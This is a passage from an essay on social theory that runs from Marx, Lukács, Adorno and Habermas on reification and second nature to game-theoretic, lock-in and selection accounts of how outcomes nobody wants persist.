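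Mau goes too far when he writes that the market has nothing to do with freedom, except for the freedom of capital. On Marx's own account in the *Grundrisse*, exchange helped to free people from personal masters, and being able to leave a bad employer is worth something even to someone who must then find another. The strength of the compulsion also varies a good deal with savings, public services and the number of vacancies. Mau's claim that the compulsion exists in every variety of capitalism allows for this variation but gives little indication of its size.

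### Would the process end itself?

In a passage of the *Grundrisse* now known as the "Fragment on Machines", Marx predicted that capitalism would undermine the basis of its own power. As industry relies more on science and machinery, he argued, workers do less of the producing and instead oversee it. Once direct labour is no longer the main source of wealth, labour time can no longer measure that wealth, and production based on exchange value collapses.

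Heinrich (2013), in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, objects to every step. Machines do not replace labour without limit, because capitalists use them only where they save money. A machine that lasts for 10,000 pieces adds a ten-thousandth of its cost to each piece, and it is worth buying only if this is less than the wages it saves per piece. The next step leaves the meaning of "wealth" unclear. If wealth means useful things, labour was never its one great source, since fertile soil and tools also contribute. If it means value in Marx's sense, machines pass on the value of the labour that went into them, so labour remains the source even when few people work on the final product.

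According to Heinrich, labour time also remains the measure of value, because what counts has always been the time needed under average social conditions, as in the example of the 12 and 24 articles, rather than the time a particular worker spends. Finally, even if value became hard to measure, Marx gives no reason why capitalist production should then collapse.

Heinrich attributes these weaknesses partly to when Marx was writing. A world economic crisis began in 1857, and Marx, who expected a revolution to follow, was afraid of finishing his book too late. The crisis soon passed and capitalism emerged stronger. In *Capital*, Marx discusses the same machines without predicting that they will lead to collapse. He had earlier seen a fatal contradiction in the fact that capitalists measure wealth by labour time and yet keep reducing that time. He now treats this as a riddle posed by the eighteenth-century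 economist François Quesnay, who asked why people who care only about exchange value would keep making their goods cheaper. Marx answers that they care about the surplus-value they can get from a sale, which cheaper production can increase even as the value of each article falls.

Heinrich makes a convincing case that *Capital* supersedes the Fragment. His replies about wealth and measurement assume the labour theory of value, but his last objection and the history of the crisis do not. Postone, who drew heavily on the Fragment, read it differently. He thought that machinery opens a growing gap between what people could do with their productive powers and what they have to do to produce value. He did not expect an automatic collapse, but he thought people might act on this gap.

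### What depends on the labour theory of value?

The main objection to the labour theory is that competition pulls prices away from labour values whenever industries use different proportions of machinery and labour, which they nearly always do. Suppose that two firms in different industries each spend 100. The first spends 80 on machines and materials and 20 on wages, while the second spends 20 on machines and materials and 80 on wages. Both use up all their machines and materials, and their workers add twice as much value as they receive in wages. If goods sold at their labour values, the first firm would sell its output for 120 and the second for 180. Investors would then leave the first industry for the second until both earned the same return, with each firm selling its output for 150.

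Marx knew this and addressed it in the third volume of *Capital*, which Engels published in 1894. He replied that competition only redistributes the value that labour has created. In the example, the two outputs sell for 300 in total before and after the change, and total profit remains 100. As Mau recalls, Marx compared capitalists to "hostile brothers" who divide the loot of other people's labour. The economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk objected in 1896 that the third volume contradicts the first. Another difficulty is that firms also buy their machines and materials at the altered prices. Once one corrects for this, total price and total profit cannot in general both match their values. Ian Steedman argued in *Marx after Sraffa* (1977) that labour values are unnecessary because one can calculate prices and profits directly from production methods and wages.

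Some Marxists respond by valuing machines and materials at the prices firms paid for them, which restores both totals. Others, including Heinrich and Postone, take the theory to explain why people's labour counts socially only when its products sell, and deny that it was ever mainly about relative prices. This second reply avoids the arithmetical problem, but a theory that does not predict prices cannot support the claims that a day's work always adds 6 shillings or that the price must settle at 9 pence.

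Ordinary competition would lead to a slightly different price. Before the innovation, capitalists earned 12 pence on an outlay of 132, or about 9 percent. If they expect the same return on an outlay of 204, the price settles at about 9¼ pence. A rival who still spends 11 pence on each article goes out of business at either price.

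## What did Lukács, Adorno and Habermas add?

Marx applied his idea of fetishism to things that people make for sale. Georg Simmel (1858–1918), a philosopher and sociologist in Berlin, thought this was a special case of something that happens to everything people create, including art, science and law. He called the general process the "tragedy of culture" in a 1911 essay.

Simmel argues that people become cultivated by taking in what others have made. He calls all of these things *objective culture*, and the part that one person absorbs her *subjective culture*. Objective culture can grow without limit, but a person has only limited time and attention for absorbing it. Each field also develops by its own logic. For example, philologists who have perfected a method for editing texts go on to use it on texts that hardly anyone needs. People end up surrounded by products that they can neither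 absorb nor quite ignore. Simmel calls this a tragedy because the damage comes from the same creative activity that cultivates people.

A large library doesn't force anybody to read, so an excess of books is not yet a second nature in the critical sense. But a scientist must publish to keep her post and must know the recent work in her field to publish, and every article she adds gives her colleagues more to read. That process passes the four tests, but it depends on how universities hire, which Simmel's general account of culture leaves out.

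### A world of dead conventions

Georg Lukács (1885–1971), a Hungarian philosopher who had studied with Simmel, wrote about second nature in *The Theory of the Novel* (1916), before he became a Marxist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Georg [György] Lukács*, he believed that the Greeks of Homer's time found meaning in their existing institutions, but that modern institutions had become mere conventions and people could now find meaning only in their inner lives. He thought the novel suited this condition because it follows individuals who look for meaning in the world and fail to find it.

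Lukács describes second nature as structures "made by man for man" that have become rigid and alien, a "charnel-house of long-dead interiorities". People once put their own convictions into these structures, but their descendants inherit them without the convictions. Moretti, in *Lukács's Theory of the Novel*, stresses that the lost meaning was human and never divine.

Theodor Fontane's novel *Effi Briest* (1895) contains a good example. A Prussian official discovers that his wife had an affair more than six years earlier. He feels no hatred for the other man and still loves his wife, but he has told a friend, and now that somebody else knows, he believes he must fight a duel. He kills the man, divorces his wife and is miserable afterwards, for the sake of a code of honour he barely believes in. The code survives because each man who obeys it confirms to the others that they would lose their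 standing if they disobeyed.

Homeric Greece was probably never as harmonious as Lukács imagined. The *Iliad* begins with two commanders quarrelling over a captured woman, and slaves like her are unlikely to have found their society meaningful. Lukács also said little in 1916 about how people might escape dead conventions. He joined the Hungarian Communist Party in 1918, served in the short-lived revolutionary government of 1919 and fled to Vienna when it fell. There he wrote *History and Class Consciousness*.

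### Reification

The longest essay in that book, *Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat* (Lukács, 1923), is about *reification*, in which "a relation between people takes on the character of a thing". Marx had described this for goods on a market. Lukács argues that once people buy nearly everything they need and sell their own labour, it happens throughout social life.

Lukács begins with the factory. Under the methods of the American engineer Frederick Taylor, managers split a job into small operations and measure how long each should take. The worker finds the process ready-made, and his personal habits count as "mere sources of error". He can only watch the process and fit in with it, an attitude Lukács calls *contemplative*.

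Lukács extends this beyond the factory by drawing on the sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), who called the spread of calculation and general rules *rationalization*. A firm that invests years ahead needs to predict what courts and officials will do. Weber therefore compared the modern judge to a vending machine that takes in files and fees at the top and delivers a verdict, with reasons, at the bottom. He also observed that clerks, soldiers and university assistants resemble factory workers, because someone else owns the equipment they need.

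Lukács concludes that nearly everyone in capitalist society adopts the contemplative attitude. A businessman calculates how techniques will develop and an insurer estimates how many houses will burn, but both take the laws behind these events as given. Lukács thinks they differ from a machine operator only in degree. He writes that an individual can use economic laws to his advantage but cannot change the process. This is close to the fourth test for second nature, and it fits Marx's manufacturer, who has to respond to a price of 10 pence however well he understands it.

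Reification is therefore a real constraint as well as a way of thinking. People who spend their lives adapting to fixed laws come to believe that society has such laws by nature. Lukács thought economic crises exposed this mistake. Managers can calculate each part of the economy precisely, but nobody plans how the parts fit together. In ordinary times they fit well enough that nobody notices the fit is partly luck.

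The evidence for all this is thin. Lukács supports his claims about courts and offices mainly by quoting Weber, and real judges often disagree about the same statute. He also overlooks that calculable rules protect people. An official who has to follow published rules can't easily favour his relatives, and Hegel had good reasons for wanting laws that ordinary citizens could know in advance.

### Why Lukács put his hopes in the proletariat

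Lukács believed that wage workers could dissolve reification because of their place in it. An extra hour of work is a quantity of something the employer buys, but it is also an hour of the worker's life, so she can't experience it merely as a quantity. This gives her a reason the employer lacks to notice that something is wrong with treating labour as a commodity.

In a later part of *History & Class Consciousness*, Lukács calls a worker's insight that she is a commodity the "self-consciousness of the object". The insight itself changes her, because ordinary commodities have no awareness of what they are and can't object to being sold. Workers can also discover that they themselves produce the capital on which they depend. Lukács called the proletariat the "identical subject-object" of history, meaning that it both undergoes the historical process and carries it out.

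Lukács's example is the length of the working day. An employer, as a buyer, normally has the right to use the labour he has bought, and a worker, as a seller, has the right to limit how much she sells. The rules of the market support both sides equally, so they can't determine how many hours she should work. Marx had concluded that force decides between equal rights. For Lukács, economic "laws" no longer determine the outcome here, and people have to settle it themselves.

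Lukács thought that people must abolish reified relations in practice, not just understand them, because these relations are the actual forms of social life. He writes that reification is "irremovable" for the individual, and that only a class can change society as a whole.

By 1923 workers in Germany and Hungary had already refused to rise in support of revolutionary regimes, as Westerman recalls in *The Reification of Consciousness*, which was awkward for this theory. Lukács distinguished what workers actually think from an "imputed" class consciousness, which they would have if they fully grasped their situation. This protects the theory too well, because no strike, vote or survey can count against claims about what workers *would* think. It also makes it easier for a party to claim to speak for them, and Lukács did consider the Communist Party indispensable. Nor does he explain why a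 worker who fully understands her situation should risk her job in a strike that others may not join.

### Lukács against himself

In his *Preface to the New Edition, 1967*, Lukács harshly criticized his own book. He now thought it would have taken a "miracle" for imputed consciousness to turn into revolutionary practice. His main criticism was that he had followed Hegel in confusing alienation with *objectification*.

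Objectification is giving a thought or purpose a form outside oneself. A carpenter objectifies a plan in a table, and a speaker objectifies a thought in a sentence. People cannot live together without doing this, and the result may be good or bad. Lukács uses "alienation" only for social conditions in which the things people have made subjugate or cripple them. He credits this distinction to Marx's 1844 manuscripts, which he read in Moscow in 1930, soon after scholars had deciphered them.

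Without this distinction, every institution would count as a loss of freedom. If making anything lasting means losing part of oneself, people can be free only by taking back everything they have made. A tenants' association would become alienating as soon as it wrote down its rules, and a good law would be as alienating as a bad one. The theory would also be a weaker criticism of capitalism, since all human life would share the same fault. Lukács had wanted to abolish alienation, but he saw that his book encouraged philosophers who regarded it as an eternal human condition.

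The corrected view requires asking what each institution does to the people who live with it, and that requires a standard of harm. Lukács's standard in 1967 was whether an institution brings the "essence of man" into conflict with people's existence, which is hard to apply without agreeing on what that essence is. In his unfinished late work he proposed the free development of human capacities as the basic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some of his students found the argument too unclear.

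The sincerity of the 1967 preface is open to doubt. Lukács admits that in 1929 he published a self-criticism he did not believe, to avoid expulsion from the party. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls parts of the preface unjustified and "externally motivated". It also notes that the book had described resistance to reification as a struggle without end, which suggests that the young Lukács never expected all fixed institutions to dissolve. Feenberg, in *Marx and Lukács*, calls Lukács's failure to appreciate his own early work one of the ironies of intellectual history. The distinction between objectification and alienation is sound even if Lukács was unfair to his younger self.

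### Nature as history and history as nature

Theodor Adorno (1903–1969) took up the idea of second nature in a 1932 lecture, "The Idea of Natural-History". He attacked the habit of treating nature as what has always been there and history as what people change. He proposed looking for history in whatever seems most natural, and for nature in whatever seems most historical.

The Lüneburg Heath in northern Germany illustrates the first half of this proposal. Visitors go there to see unspoilt nature, but farmers cleared the original forest and their sheep kept the trees from growing back. The way people talk about unemployment illustrates the other half. Employers decide whom to hire and governments decide what to spend, yet a person who loses her job may hear that the labour market is weak this year, as she might hear that the winter is cold, and she can do about as little to change it.

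The lecture combines two sources. Adorno took from *The Theory of the Novel* the idea that a world made by people can harden into something alien. The other source was a 1928 study of German baroque drama by Walter Benjamin (1892–1940). Baroque playwrights filled the stage with corpses and ruins. Benjamin read the ruin, a human work turning back into nature, as an image of history as decay. But he saw that nature passes away too, so it can't symbolize permanence. For Adorno this meant that a second nature, however rigid, came into being and can pass away.

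Adorno directed the argument against Martin Heidegger, who had described "historicity" as a basic structure of human existence. He objected that this makes even history timeless, since it replaces particular events with a permanent capacity for having them. *What Would Be Different*, a book on Adorno, suggests approaching the lecture through Hegel's fear that second nature may decay into a "spiritual mechanism", the danger Hegel had in mind when he said that habit can kill a man.

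Adorno never gave up the project. The *Introduction* to a book about his thinking on nature follows it from the lecture to his late works, including *Negative Dialectics* (1966), where he still wants to see "all history as nature". His method is better at casting doubt on claims that something is simply natural than at establishing that something historical has become inescapable. Old pollen can show that a heath was once a forest, but showing that people cannot escape a market requires finding out what happens to those who try to leave it.

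### From mastery over nature to mastery over people

Adorno and Max Horkheimer (1895–1973), who had led the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, fled the Nazis and wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1944) in the United States. They no longer shared Lukács's faith in the proletariat and wanted to explain why a civilisation proud of its reason had ended in barbarism.

In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno argue that people tried to master nature because they feared it, and to do so learned to see natural things as interchangeable material for their purposes. This mastery also required discipline. People had to suppress their own impulses, and some organised the labour of others, so they came to treat themselves and one another as material too.

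Horkheimer and Adorno illustrate this with Homer's story of the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus plugs his rowers' ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. The rowers can't hear the song and must keep rowing. Odysseus hears it but can't act on it, and the more he begs to be freed, the tighter they bind him. They all escape the danger, but only because he commands the rowers and restrains himself.

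Vandenberghe, in *Reification*, a history of the concept, remarks that Horkheimer and Adorno make reification look like a feature of civilisation itself and almost end up indicting reason as such. This is the weakness of their argument. Domination on the ship has a more specific cause than the mastery of nature, which is that Odysseus gives the orders. Villagers who dig a well together also master nature, but none of them has to rule the others. Horkheimer and Adorno make a plausible case that techniques of control can spread from things to people, but they don't show that they must. Vandenberghe also identifies a paradox, which is that critics of reification describe a world in which people have become powerless objects, yet address somebody who could still change it.

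Philip Højme has used *Dialectic of Enlightenment* to criticize the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of existential risk. Bostrom defines existential risks as threats that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In 2013 he included the possibility that humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", which he defined partly as having close to the greatest achievable control over nature. Horkheimer and Adorno thought that the pursuit of such control was itself a source of catastrophe.

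Bostrom has a strong reply, since nobody can deflect an asteroid without technology, and he too has warned at length that new technologies may be dangerous. But the objection exposes a value judgement in his definition. If people chose to live well with modest technology and never changed their minds, he would have to count that as an existential catastrophe.

### Habermas separates system and lifeworld

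Jürgen Habermas, once Adorno's assistant, thought that *Dialectic of Enlightenment* undermined itself. If reason is only an instrument of domination, the book's own reasoning is suspect. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he replied that people also use reason to reach agreement. Someone who makes a claim in ordinary conversation implies that she could defend it, and her listeners may accept it or ask for reasons. Adorno's account of domination had no place for this kind of reason.

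Habermas therefore distinguishes two ways of coordinating what people do. The *lifeworld* is the background of shared knowledge, norms and relationships in which people come to an understanding by talking, as when parents raise children or friends settle quarrels. A *system* coordinates people through the consequences of their actions, whether or not they agree. Habermas names two systems, the economy and the state administration.

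Each system has a *steering medium* that takes the place of discussion. In the economy this is money. A customer doesn't have to convince the baker that she deserves a loaf, because her payment gives him reason enough to hand it over. In the administration it is power. A tax office can collect what a person owes without winning her over each time, because it can enforce the bill. With these media, millions of strangers can cooperate even though they could never discuss everything with one another.

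Unlike Marx, Habermas accepts that markets and bureaucracies run largely by themselves, and he sees this as a gain in efficiency that no modern society could do without. He objects when money and power displace language in activities that depend on it, such as raising children or debating what is just. Paying a child to apologize, for example, does not make the child sorry. Habermas calls this displacement the *colonization* of the lifeworld, and it is his version of reification.

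The welfare state is one of Habermas's main examples. Benefits give people real security in illness and old age. But to pay them, an office has to fit a person's situation into a legal category and settle it with money, even when she also needs company or advice. Something similar happens in schools when parents and officials treat teaching as a series of administrative decisions to contest. He thinks such intrusions spread because the economy has to keep growing. Governments compensate people for the strains this causes with more consumer goods and services, which bring money and administration further into their private lives.

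*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) gives some support to part of this. It reports an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents picked up their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Late pickups there roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt obliged not to keep the teachers waiting, and the fine let them treat the teachers' extra time as a service they could buy. The study shows that money can displace a norm and that the norm may not return. It doesn't show that economic growth drives such changes, since the researchers arranged this one.

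Habermas's criticism is thus more selective than Lukács's was in 1923. He objects to an uncontrolled process when it takes over something that people can do well only by talking to each other. A drawback of this approach is that it largely leaves out nature. Nelson (2011) argues in *Revisiting the Dialectic of Environment* that by separating labour from dialogue, Habermas repeats the old division between nature and spirit that Adorno had tried to overcome.

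### Are there any systems without norms?

Habermas described the economy and the administration as areas of "norm-free sociality". Axel Honneth and the American philosopher Thomas McCarthy both objected that no such areas exist. Employees rely on trust, fairness and a sense of what their colleagues may reasonably expect. Unions that want to slow down a firm without striking can tell their members to work to rule, that is, to do exactly what the regulations require and nothing more. This works because formal rules alone are not enough to run a business.

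Honneth added that Habermas had created a matching fiction, a lifeworld free of power. Families talk things over, but a husband who controls the household's money can often ignore his wife's arguments. McCarthy was more concerned about democracy. He thought Habermas had borrowed too much from systems theory, which describes organisations as self-regulating, and so had given up on the idea that employees and citizens might govern these organisations.

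Habermas conceded in his reply that "norm-free" was a misleading expression. He had never meant that people in firms and offices stop talking or have no morals, only that their agreement is not what finally holds these organisations together. A manager may discuss a plan with her staff for weeks, but they all know that she has the legal authority to end the discussion with an instruction.

This reply preserves a real difference between system and lifeworld, but makes it a matter of degree. How often the manager can fall back on an instruction depends on employment law, unions and whether the staff elect some of the board. People can change all of these, so McCarthy's objection still has force. Habermas mainly wanted to stop money and power from spreading into the lifeworld, but if firms and offices already depend on norms, people also have some means of reforming those organisations from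 within.

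## How can an outcome nobody wants keep itself going?

The critical theorists described how a social process can confront people as a fixed fact, but apart from Marx's example of competing manufacturers, they rarely explained step by step what keeps such a process going. Later social scientists worked out several mechanisms that could keep one going, though their research began with the simpler question of why actions have unexpected results at all.

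### Surprise and persistence

Robert Merton asked this question in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), twelve years before his parable of the bank run. He listed five sources of unanticipated consequences. People may not know enough. They may make an error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want an immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will follow. They may hold a value that tells them to act regardless of the consequences. Merton's example, which he took from Max Weber, is the ascetic Protestants whose hard work and thrift made them rich, and whose wealth then undermined their asceticism. Finally, a public prediction may change the behaviour it is about. Merton thought Marx's forecast of growing misery had encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the trend Marx had predicted.

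Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, describes these sources as cognitive factors that keep people from anticipating consequences correctly. They explain why a result surprises people, but not why it lasts. Planners who widen a road to relieve congestion may be surprised when the new lanes fill up, but they can hardly be surprised after it has happened several times. A driver might ignore the consequences for years because she thinks only of getting home, but Merton's list doesn't explain why she would drive just as much after thinking about them carefully.

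### Farmers who cause floods

The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre (1905–1980) came closer to an explanation in his *Critique of Dialectical Reason* (1960). *Sartre and Problems in the Philosophy of Ecology* (McBride, 1991) summarises his best-known example, which is about Chinese peasants. For several thousand years, they cleared trees from fields and mountainsides for farmland. Without the trees, topsoil washed into the great rivers and clogged them, and they flooded the northern plain. Sartre remarks that an enemy who wanted to persecute the people of the plain would have sent mercenaries to do what the peasants had done themselves and strip the mountains of trees.

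Sartre calls this *counter-finality*, a result that defeats the purpose of the people who produced it because they all acted the same way. Clearing a single plot would have made no noticeable difference to the rivers, so a peasant who spared his own trees would have had less to eat and would still have been flooded as often.

In *Happy Birthday*, an introduction to the *Critique*, Boncardo (2020) connects this to what Sartre calls *seriality*. People form a series when each does what anyone else in the same position would do, and does it because the others will do it anyway. During an inflation, for example, a shopper who expects prices to rise stocks up before other shoppers can, and so helps push prices up. Everyone in a series is equally powerless, and Sartre thinks this shared powerlessness gives the series its force. No member can find the person responsible, because the pressure always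 comes from somebody else.

The floods pass three of the four tests for second nature, but the third is doubtful. A flood on the plain gives a farmer in the hills no reason to clear more land. The process would sustain itself if families who lost their fields moved uphill and cleared new ones, but that claim about Chinese history would need its own evidence. And if the people in the hills stayed dry while strangers downstream lost their crops, the clearing harmed others without defeating the hill farmers' own purpose. Loess, the yellow soil of northern China, also erodes easily even where nobody farms it, so peasants can't have caused all of the silt.

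Jon Elster put Sartre's idea into logical form in *Logic and Society* (1978). Each farmer can gain a dry field by clearing his plot if the others leave their trees standing, but it doesn't follow that all of them can do so together. If F(x) means that x succeeds and ◇ means "it is possible that", then ∀x ◇F(x) does not imply ◇∀x F(x). Inferring the second from the first is the fallacy of composition. For Elster, counter-finality arises when everyone acts on an assumption that could be true of any one of them but can't be true of all. In an example he takes from Marx, every employer would like to pay his own workers little while other employers pay theirs well, because other employers' workers are his customers. If they all cut wages, none can sell as much as they had hoped.

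Elster's definition still relies on a mistake, since each person overlooks that the others will do the same. People could presumably learn from this mistake, so explaining an outcome that lasts after everyone has understood it requires a case in which nobody is mistaken.

### Ten hotels on a lake

Suppose ten hotels share a lake, and each can expand by putting up cabins for the season. A hotel's cabins earn its owner 3, but they also pollute the water, which costs each of the ten hotels 1, including the one that built them. If *k* of the other hotels expand, an owner ends up with −*k* if she holds back and 3 − 1 − *k*, or 2 − *k*, if she expands. She is therefore 2 better off expanding, whatever the others do.

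| Other hotels that expand | Her result if she holds back | Her result if she expands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

Each set of cabins brings in 3 and does 10 in damage, but nine tenths of the damage falls on other people. So all ten expand, and each ends up 7 worse off than in a season when nobody does.

Even if each hotel owner saw this table and could predict exactly what the others would do, expanding would still pay her 2 more than holding back. The game is a larger version of the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which two suspects each do better by confessing but would both be better off if neither did. Elster points out that players in such a game don't need to anticipate one another's choices, only to know how choices affect results. The lake differs from Diamond's bank run, in which a depositor who expected the others to stay calm would leave her money in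 the bank.

Whether the hotels lose by expanding depends on how many there are. With two hotels, both would expand and each would be 1 better off than before. With three, they would break even. With four or more, they would all lose, because each would suffer damage of at least 4 and earn only 3 from its own cabins.

The owners can also escape this outcome. A charge of slightly more than 2 for each set of cabins would stop them all from expanding, so nobody would ever have to pay it. They might even manage without a charge if they face the same choice every season. Suppose they agree to hold back for as long as everybody does. An owner who breaks the agreement gains 2 now and loses 7 in every later season. If she values money next season at a fraction δ of money today, cheating doesn't pay as long as 2 ≤ 7δ/(1 − δ). This holds when δ is at least 2/9, and most people are more patient than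 that.

This kind of cooperation requires owners to notice cheating and to believe that the others will respond to it, even though responding ruins the lake for everybody. A known final season also undermines cooperation, because everyone would expand in that season anyway. Threatening to expand then deters no one in the season before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier season. Real people don't follow this reasoning consistently. According to Elster, players in very long experimental games cooperate for a long time even when they know the end date, and Elinor Ostrom later studied communities that have kept similar agreements for generations.

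The game explains why no owner can end the process alone, and why it continues for as long as the gains and losses stay the same. The incentive to put up more cabins was there from the start; the cabins don't create it, and nothing the owners do removes it. Other processes strengthen their own incentives as they continue, and these are harder to escape because delay makes them worse.

### Lock-in

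The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) imagines one such process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Cars have just come to an island where drivers may use either side of the road and have no preference between them. Traffic is a mess at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead, it becomes safer for everybody else, and soon all drivers use it. Which side wins may depend on a chance event such as a dog running into the road on the first morning. Afterwards, paying individual drivers to use the other side would only cause accidents.

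An outcome nobody wants can keep itself going through *lock-in*, a state in which past adoption makes switching to an alternative too costly for each adopter. Arthur's model describes how lock-in develops when people choose between two new machines, A and B. Buyers arrive one at a time in a random order, and each keeps the machine she buys. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. Each machine improves as more people buy it, because its users' experience leads to better designs.

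Suppose that buyers value the machine they prefer at 10 and the other at 7, and that each earlier sale of a machine adds 1 to its value. At first everybody buys her own favourite. But if A gets four sales ahead, a buyer who prefers B values A at 7 + 4 = 11 and B at 10, leaving out the equal number of sales that adds the same amount to both. She buys A, as does everyone after her, and each sale adds to the lead. The same happens for B if it gets four sales ahead. Each machine has an even chance of winning, and it takes sixteen buyers on average to decide the outcome, though four are enough if the first four all prefer the same machine.

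The longer the process runs, the more a change costs. With A four sales ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would bring those who prefer B back to it. A hundred sales later, the subsidy would have to be more than 101. Arthur (1989) concludes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily dislodge a technology once it has won. He adds that expectations can make lock-in worse. If buyers also care how many others will use the same machine later, they have a reason to pick the likely winner before it has won.

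Lock-in need not be bad. In this example, half the buyers get the machine they prefer, and the overall result would have been no better if B had won. With different numbers, lock-in can be harmful. Suppose all buyers are alike, A starts at 10 and gains 1 with each sale, and B starts at 7 but gains 2. The first buyer takes A, which makes it still more attractive to the second, so nobody ever tries B. The eleventh buyer gets a machine worth 20. If the first ten had bought B, she could have had one worth 27. Every buyer made the best choice available to her, but everyone from the fifth onwards would have been better off if the earlier buyers had chosen B.

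### The case of the keyboard

The most famous example of harmful lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) argues that the market settled too early on the wrong system. Offices bought QWERTY typewriters because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had the machines. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and the US Navy reported after wartime tests that typists who switched to it soon gained enough speed to cover the cost of their retraining.

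Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found it weak. The Navy's tests compared the two groups of typists unfairly, and Dvorak, then serving as a Navy expert on such studies, may well have been involved in them. In a more careful test for the US government in 1956, ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice on Dvorak's layout to regain their old speed. With further training, they improved less than colleagues who had stayed with QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that QWERTY won its position against many competing typewriters, so its success was not simply an accident of being first.

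Their broader objection is that somebody could make money from a much better alternative. In the harmful example above, a firm that owned machine B could pay the first buyer a little over 3 to choose it and the second a little over 1. The third would then choose B without being paid, because B would be worth 11 and A still only 10. The firm could recover the roughly 4 it had spent from later customers. Arthur's model rules this out by assuming that the technologies are open to all, so that nobody can set their price or promote them. The objection is strong where a company owns the better technology and knows that it is better. It is much weaker where nobody can charge for the improvement, as with a change in which side of the road people drive on, or where investors can't easily tell in advance which of two untried machines will improve faster.

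QWERTY is therefore a reasonable example of a standard that sustained itself, but a poor example of an outcome that nobody wants. A typist can now change her computer's keyboard layout in its settings without asking anyone. If few people do, it is probably because they would gain little for the effort of retraining. A strong lead can also disappear. The profile *W. Brian Arthur* cites Facebook and Myspace as an example of how one company can get ahead and lock in a market, but Myspace had led Facebook for several years before it lost.

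### Does it help to know who benefits?

Lock-in usually benefits somebody, if only the company that makes the winning machine, so people may try to explain a lasting outcome by pointing to those who benefit from it. Elster accused Marx and many later Marxists of doing this without saying how the benefit was supposed to produce the outcome. His criticism appeared in Theory and Society's *Volume 11, Issue 4* (1982), along with a reply by the philosopher G. A. Cohen.

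In a letter of 1870, Marx discussed the hostility between English and Irish workers in England. This hostility weakened the working class and so helped employers, and Marx wrote that the press, the pulpit and the comic papers kept it alive artificially. Elster finds another explanation more plausible. People who feel dominated may console themselves by looking down on someone else, and English workers could have done this without encouragement. Employers would then have profited from a quarrel they hadn't started. To show that the hostility continued because it benefited employers, one would have to trace how that benefit led somebody to act in ways that kept the hostility going.

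A *functional explanation* explains something by its useful effects. Cohen had defended such explanations in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). Suppose workshops in some industry grow into factories when, and only when, greater size would lower costs. Cohen argues that we can reasonably say they grow *because* size lowers costs, even before we know whether managers planned it or small workshops failed. Someone who has never heard of evolution can likewise see that insects keep developing resistance to pesticides because it protects them.

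Elster came to accept that this is hard to fault in principle, but he kept some practical objections. A regular pattern requires many cases, and capitalism seems to have arisen only once. A third factor may also produce both the outcome and the benefit. In an example Elster takes from the historian Paul Veyne, the poor in ancient Greece and Rome tended to resign themselves to their position where inequality was severe. Their resignation was useful to the rulers, who did not have to arrange it. Severe inequality explains both the resignation and its usefulness.

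For second nature, Elster's practical objections matter more than Cohen's point of principle. The processes are mostly large and few in number, so there is seldom a pattern to rely on, and the third test already requires showing how the process keeps itself going. But Cohen is right that not knowing a mechanism is different from knowing that there is none. One mechanism he suggested, in which some firms fail and others take their place, deserves separate treatment because it can work even if nobody in the industry understands what is happening.

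### Selection

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago by car and pick their roads at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows this can predict that the only cars still moving before long will be on that road, although no driver knew where to go. Markets can work in a similar way. Firms that happen to make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, so the survivors look as if they had calculated well. Alchian stressed that they need only make *some* profit, which can be far below the maximum.

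The hotels on the lake show how selection can maintain a harmful outcome. Suppose that each hotel earns 8 a season before anyone puts up cabins, and 1 once all ten have them. One owner then takes down her cabins because she cares about the lake. Her nine competitors' earnings rise to 2 each, but her hotel loses 1 every season, so she will eventually have to sell. If the buyer puts up cabins, all ten hotels earn 1 again. Other owners who care about the lake may arrive later, but they will also have to sell if they go without cabins.

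Selection explains which kinds of communities or firms remain, but not why any one of them acted as it did. In a story of Cohen's, a prophet visits ten communities that will fall apart without a religion. One accepts his teaching because its people like his looks, and the other nine perish. Cohen's point is that the surviving community's need for a religion does not explain why it became religious. That is true, but selection does explain why all the communities that still exist are religious, since the others are gone.

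The strength of selection depends on the industry. In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s* (2006), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all of the growth in labour productivity in American retail came from more productive new stores replacing less productive ones that closed. In manufacturing, existing plants contribute much more. Selection is weaker still where a patent, a subsidy or a wealthy owner protects a firm from its losses. Selection also takes time, and Elster doubts the comparison with biology because social conditions usually change faster than organisations can adapt to them.

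### Telling the mechanisms apart

Lock-in, selection and incentives like those on the lake can all have the same result, with everybody doing something that leaves them worse off. Suppose all the shops in a town open on Sundays. Their owners complain that they sell no more in seven days than they used to in six, and that they never see their families.

One piece of evidence is how the advantage of opening changes with the number of shops that open. On the lake, expanding was worth 2 however many hotels did it. If the shops are in that situation, opening on Sunday would pay even for a shop that did it alone, since it would have all the customers. If they are locked in, opening pays only because most other shops also open and people have got into the habit of coming to town, so a shop that opened alone would find the streets empty.

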